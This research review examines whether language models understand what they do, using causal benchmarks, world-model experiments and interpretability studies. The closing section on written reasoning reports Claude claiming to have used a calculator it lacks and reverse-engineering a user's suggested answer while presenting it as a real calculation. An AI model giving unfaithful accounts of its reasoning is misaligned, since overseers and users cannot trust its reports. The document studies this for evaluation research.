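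Zečević and colleagues point out that a language model can answer a causal question without inferring the answer from data. A researcher could work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring temperatures at many altitudes, but a model can get that conclusion from Wikipedia. They conjecture that models answer causal questions correctly by reciting relations like this one, and call such models "causal parrots".

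They also suggest that understanding means learning from measurements, which reading the article doesn't involve. That is too strict, since few people who understand why mountaintops are cold have measured anything. The objection is stronger as a warning about new cases, because a model that has only memorised a sentence about altitude may be unable to answer a question the sentence doesn't cover.

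Testers can respond by replacing the drug, the severity and the recovery with invented variables such as "zuph", "wib" and "lorp". No article describes how these are related, so the model has to use the information in the question. Testers can also describe a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where air gets warmer with altitude, so that reciting the usual fact gives the wrong answer.

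### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, uses both methods. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item starts from a diagram of which variables influence which. A program calculates the yes-or-no answer to a question at one of Pearl's levels, and a template puts the problem into words.

The question also includes the diagram and the probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that CLadder therefore doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence justifies a causal claim at all. In the drug example, the model would be told that severity affects who gets the drug, whereas a doctor reading the raw figures would have to suspect it.

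Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested models from several years:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on Jin and colleagues' original questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on those that defy common sense. It couldn't have reached those scores by reciting facts about the world.

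Clarke and colleagues suspect a different kind of parroting, in which models have learned patterns in how a program generates CLadder's questions. Many questions about a treatment's effect give two probabilities first, and comparing them nearly always yields the answer. In another type, the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". A simple classifier that used such features, along with question length, got 86.8% right. The questions have been online since 2023, so newer models could have learned the same patterns.

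The team also removed the background and the diagram from the questions, which lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, although the remaining probabilities may still have hinted at the diagram. When the team removed probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

The deletions show that models can earn part of a CLadder score without causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues say superficial patterns most likely explain the high scores, but their detailed results fit this poorly. On questions where the word "not" reveals the answer, the classifier scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning, scored only 69.7%. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules, the classifier was no better than chance, at 48.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%. A model that relied on the classifier's shortcuts would have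 done well on the first set and poorly on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned subtler shortcuts, so a high score remains weak evidence of causal reasoning, but the study doesn't show that the model lacks it.

Clarke and colleagues' last piece of evidence is CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while their classifier got 79.1%. This would be a serious failure to generalise for the commercial models, but oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and a fault in the prompt or the answer key could also produce such scores.

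Models do much better with tables of counts like the one above. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of an outcome if someone imposed a treatment, and their answers were almost exactly right. The comparison of all seven models used only five of the tables, and these tables supplied every number needed. Still, the models applied the formula for interventions to cases that no article describes.

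Questions without a single right answer are harder to grade. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask models questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another language model, GPT-5.4, splits each answer into causal steps and checks that the answer states them. It also grades the answer against requirements written for that question. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.62 out of 100. This score isn't the share of right answers, because the check on the steps ignores whether they are true. The grader also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. But the method can catch answers that start from the imagined world and then reason as if they were in the real one, a fault that yes-or-no questions hide.

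### A city map that can't exist

Someone who knows a city can give directions for different trips that all fit one map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them. They gave the networks each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and trained them to predict the next direction without showing them a map. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that varied to simulate traffic, and a third on random wandering.

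Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Columns are so rarely full that a program picking them at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

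Their own measures look more than one step ahead. *Compression* relies on the fact that the streets ahead don't depend on how a driver got there:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination.
2. Find two routes that reach the intersection, such as "north, east" and "east, north".
3. List the continuations the network accepts after each route, meaning those in which it gives every turn a probability above 1%.
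4. Count an error if it accepts a continuation after one route but not after the other, since both routes end at the same corner.

The *distinction* test starts from two different situations, where some continuation must be legal in one but not the other, such as going east when only one of two corners has a street to the east. The test takes the shortest such continuations from the true map and measures what share the network gets right. A network that treated every corner alike would pass the compression test perfectly, so networks have to pass both tests.

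| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Trips completed | With detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Varied | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both measures. To create detours, the testers sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, and the network had to continue from there. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's success from 99% to 69%.

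Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-route network's directions for 6,400 trips. Their program fitted the directions to the real intersections and added false streets only when necessary. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because when the team put errors into correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

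The network that produced this impossible map also handled detours best. Even when the testers overrode three turns in four, it completed 74% of its trips, probably because it had trained on wandering routes. So a faulty map doesn't always cause failures. The networks that broke down also couldn't tell places apart.

### Kepler's ellipses without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned from streets to planets. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the ellipses they trace. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

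F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

The team trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had gone beyond Kepler. Endless rules fit any few examples, so what a learner expects next reveals its assumptions. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, for instance, expect 8.

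The probe applies this idea to the network. The team trained the network on a small set of new examples in which each output depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, then looked at its outputs for other cases. They did this with 100 such sets. If the network had a built-in tendency to use these Newtonian quantities, it would tend to give similar outputs for solar systems in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

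The team then trained the network to predict the force on each planet, and a program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the test could be passed.

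Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were adjacent, but it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find the force. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training to keep errors from building up. A network that received the last 100 positions then encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, while one that received only the last two encoded the force.

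The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by score would have picked the one that encoded Kepler's ellipses over the one that encoded Newton's force. However, the simulation was simpler than the original. A network may also encode a quantity without using it, and researchers can check whether it uses the quantity only by changing the network's internal activity.

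### From small networks to current models

These networks trained only on directions or coordinates, whereas a general language model has also trained on travel guides and physics textbooks. Researchers use small networks because the true map and all the training data are known. The results prove that a system can predict almost perfectly without a coherent picture of its domain, but they do not prove that current language models lack one.

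Both studies also tested some general models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, but weren't told that these ten values were forces. Their estimates of the force at the other moments were mostly poor. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it, but the experiment covered only five solar systems and required each model to write out hundreds of numbers.

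Other results depend on the domain. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted what would happen next in a text-based science simulation with 73% accuracy after three examples, up from 57% without any. On a simulated shopping site, where much more could happen next, accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s.

The newest models can be much more consistent. Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it isn't. The model should then give the report a 74% chance of being true (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). Potash asked for each of these figures in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one to fit the others. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer was 1.5 percentage points from the figure its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 1.9 points away.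 Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

For every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, since two figures that disagree can't both be right, but the link makes the check useful when nobody knows the correct answer. The check can't detect a model whose answers are consistent but all wrong.

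People's pictures of a domain aren't fully coherent either. Potash mentions the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two claims together to be more likely than one of them alone. The taxi study compared its networks with a perfect map, not with taxi drivers, who might well draw some streets at the wrong angle. Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also consist of many partly separate processes, but a person who has one ability still tends to have related ones. A driver who always knows the shortest route can usually get around a closed road as well. The network trained on shortest routes could not, which is stronger evidence that it lacks a coherent picture of the city than any misdrawn street on its map.

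## Interventions inside the model

A system's mistakes don't always reveal what it lacks. One of the taxi networks gave directions that implied an impossible map of Manhattan. But Queloz and Beckmann describe a forthcoming study, written with a colleague, that recovered an accurate map from the network's internal activity. On harder trips, the network represented the taxi's position on this map too weakly, so the signal for a wrong intersection could override it. If this account is right, the network had a coherent map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position.

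Correct answers can be just as uninformative. If someone filled LOOK-UP's table with EQUATION's predictions, the two programs would give the same answer for every time in the table, much as Block's machine would match a person in conversation. Researchers have to look inside such systems to tell them apart.

In a language model, researchers look mainly at the internal activations, which are all the numbers the model computes between input and answer. Activations change with every input, whereas the numbers that training adjusted stay fixed. The model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, later layers may remove the animal part.

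Researchers with access to a model can record its activations exactly. It is harder to find out what the activations represent and whether the model uses them.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves from 20 million games of random play. It received only lists of squares, such as "C5", and never the rules or the board.

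On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences that weren't in its training data.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time. This is a fairer baseline than always guessing "empty", which would be wrong about 47% of the time, because even random processing preserves some information about the moves.

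A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the team changed the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered, then let the network continue. If the network used this board information to choose moves, its moves should now be legal on the altered board.

When the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, the team took the network's top eight choices and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong choice counted as two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network's choices before the edit averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. After the edit, the average was 0.12, or about one wrong choice in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more impressive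 because those boards can't have appeared in the network's training data.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, a probe that only adds up weighted activations classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using "black" and "white". The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer switched a disc's colour and left an average of 0.10 errors.

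The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did, perhaps because a simpler rule works when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the network's moves in late positions, so the network probably combines several methods.

Freeborn treats this network as having an internal model of the game. On the internal-representation account, such a model is good evidence that the network understands which moves are legal, but not which moves are good, because its training games contained no strategy.

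### Copying a state from one run to another

Researchers can also intervene without a probe, by copying activations from one input to another. This is called activation patching. Suppose a network adds two numbers and multiplies the result by a third, and a researcher suspects that one group of activations, G, holds the sum:

1. Give the network (4 + 5) × 3. It answers 27.
2. Give it (2 + 6) × 7. It answers 56. Save the values of G.
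3. Run the first problem again, but replace G with the saved values and let the network finish.
4. Compare the new answer with the prediction. If G holds the sum, the network should now calculate 8 × 3 and answer 24.

An answer of 24 would be strong evidence because it is wrong for both problems. Other answers would suggest other explanations:

| Answer after the swap | What G probably holds |
|---|---|
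| 24 | The sum of the first two numbers |
| 21 | Only the first number, since (2 + 5) × 3 = 21 |
| 30 | Only the second number, since (4 + 6) × 3 = 30 |
| 56 | Everything the network needs from the second problem |
| 27 | Nothing the network uses, or something it also keeps elsewhere |

Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the suspected algorithm as a short program, here "S = a + b, then answer = S × c", and matches each intermediate step to a group of activations. The researcher then makes the same swap in both, replacing the value of S in the program and the values of G in the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer. Over many pairs of problems,

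accuracy = swaps where network and program agree / all swaps

If they agree on 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 93%. How impressive that is depends on what an unused group of activations would score. If the numbers are random digits from 1 to 9, the sums in two problems are equal about 7% of the time. In those cases the swap shouldn't change the answer, so an unused group would score about 7%. If the network reported only whether the result was odd or even, the same group would score about 72%.

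The score also depends on how much the program specifies. A program that maps each question to the right answer with no intermediate steps matches any accurate network perfectly, but it does not explain how the network works.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do it on a clock with 113 positions, numbered from 0. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing.

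They worked out the method that the networks had learned. It represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is how many times the 113 numbers go round the circle. It then combines the two angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the next number up would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network the team studied most closely instead added the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

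The team tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. The network did no better than chance without the five circles, but became slightly more accurate with only the circles left. That improvement would be very surprising if the circles were only a by-product of some other method.

The network had first memorised its training sums. The circles then developed gradually over about 8,000 passes through the training data, while the network still did badly on sums it had not seen. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only as the memorised answers faded. For much of training, test scores therefore did not show that a general method was forming.

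Researchers disagree about whether all such networks add in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called this method Pizza and the original one Clock. The average of two opposite points is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction, so Pizza needs other circles to handle those pairs. When the team kept only three circles in each of two trained networks, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network got 91.4% of them right.

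Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a trained network of each kind and found that the two networks' activations looked nearly identical at the stage where they were supposed to differ. They concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both use the same algorithm. The circles themselves are not in dispute. But since experts disagree about how two tiny networks do one kind of sum, any account of a large model's methods should be provisional.

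### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million *features* that often stand for recognisable concepts such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which, then tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in Claude itself.

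For example, Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This change shows that Claude used the state as an intermediate step, although the team also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The method is similar to activation patching, but the team inserted selected features instead of copying a whole internal state.

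To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own method of adding. Its explanation correctly describes a way to add, but not the method it used.

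The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in which Claude had to predict the year, 1995. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Claude was therefore using part of its addition method to predict the year in a citation.

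### Can a mapping fit anything?

One objection to causal abstraction is that a flexible enough mapping between activations and steps can make almost any network seem to follow almost any algorithm. Suppose G holds the separate numbers 4 and 5, but not their sum. The mapping could itself add them to get 9. When the researcher changes the sum to 8, the mapping could replace the numbers in G with 4 and 4. The network would then answer 24, as predicted, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had already added the numbers by that point, when the mapping had added them.

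Researchers can reduce this risk by allowing only simple mappings, testing them on new inputs and comparing the results with those for an untrained network. The objection applies only weakly to the later Othello study, because adding a fixed list of numbers is too simple an operation to perform much of the computation attributed to the network.

However, a mapping that is too simple, or simple in the wrong way, can miss what a network does. The first Othello team found no good simple probe because it was looking for black and white discs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar mistake about networks that multiply on a clock. Their activations looked very complicated when researchers analysed them with the tools for addition, but better-suited tools showed that the networks convert multiplication into addition.

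This works because, on a clock with a prime number of positions, every number except 0 is a power of one chosen number. With seven positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5 on that clock. To multiply two such numbers, the network only has to add their exponents. Failing to find an orderly method is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't have one.

### Partial explanations and patchworks

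A more practical objection is that researchers can explain only a small part of any large model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The mechanisms they find may also be collections of rules of thumb. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study in which Llama-3 did arithmetic using many rules that each worked only for a limited range of numbers. Such rules can still be part of a sound method. In Claude's addition, an estimate within 4 of the right answer is good enough, because only one number that close to the estimate has the correct last digit. But researchers would have to check many sums besides 36 + 59 to test whether the estimate is always that close.

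A model's methods can be more general than they look, or less general. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is eight months after June. It calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts the result to February. By contrast, when researchers trained GPT-2, an older model, to classify film reviews, it relied partly on actors' names. Replacing a name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review often reversed the classification.

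Models also have backup mechanisms. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone. They found several such sets, which shared few connections. So if disabling a mechanism makes no difference, the model may still have been using it before another mechanism took over.

Even so, Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can judge whether a model understands something without reconstructing the whole model. In their view, it is often enough to check that their three conditions hold for a particular task (sound machinery is present, activated and in control) and then to check their *scope*, the range of cases in which they hold.

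The Othello studies support them on the three conditions. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, changed it and correctly predicted the network's new moves, even though nobody has fully explained how the network works. Scope is harder to establish, especially in a large model.

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and other symptoms, and it suggested asking about problems with her vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named the condition. When the team suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of an alternative diagnosis.

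This is good evidence that Claude's first answer depended on the right diagnosis, but the question described a textbook case. In another case, about a breathless man with swollen ankles, the team couldn't tell whether Claude had really weighed one diagnosis against another. A doctor with an unusual patient would want an analysis of her own question, and that analysis might well reveal nothing useful. Queloz and Beckmann are right that a partial explanation can show how a model reached one answer. But researchers need many more cases to show that the model will reach its next answer in the same way, and most of that evidence will have to come from ordinary testing.

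### Why not just read the model's reasoning?

Reading the steps a model writes out is much easier than tracing its activations. But the written steps can replace the internal evidence only if they are *faithful*, meaning that they describe the process that produced the answer.

In one of three examples that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and its activations showed it doing so. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The team found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one.

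In the third example, Claude again had to find this cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had already worked out the final answer as 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the team changed the user's answer, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new one. A similar hint about the square root didn't change Claude's answer. A reader who saw only the written steps might have found all three calculations equally convincing.

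Claude's false account of how it adds shows that the ability to explain a method and the ability to use one can come from different mechanisms. It doesn't prove that Claude can't add or doesn't understand addition, because people also give poor accounts of how they think. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, because a model reads its earlier steps as it writes the later ones. A tester can therefore change a step and check whether the answer changes. If a model has written "4 + 5 = 9" and is about to multiply by 3, the tester can change the 9 to 8. An answer of 24 would show that the model used the written step. An answer of 27 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or corrected it.
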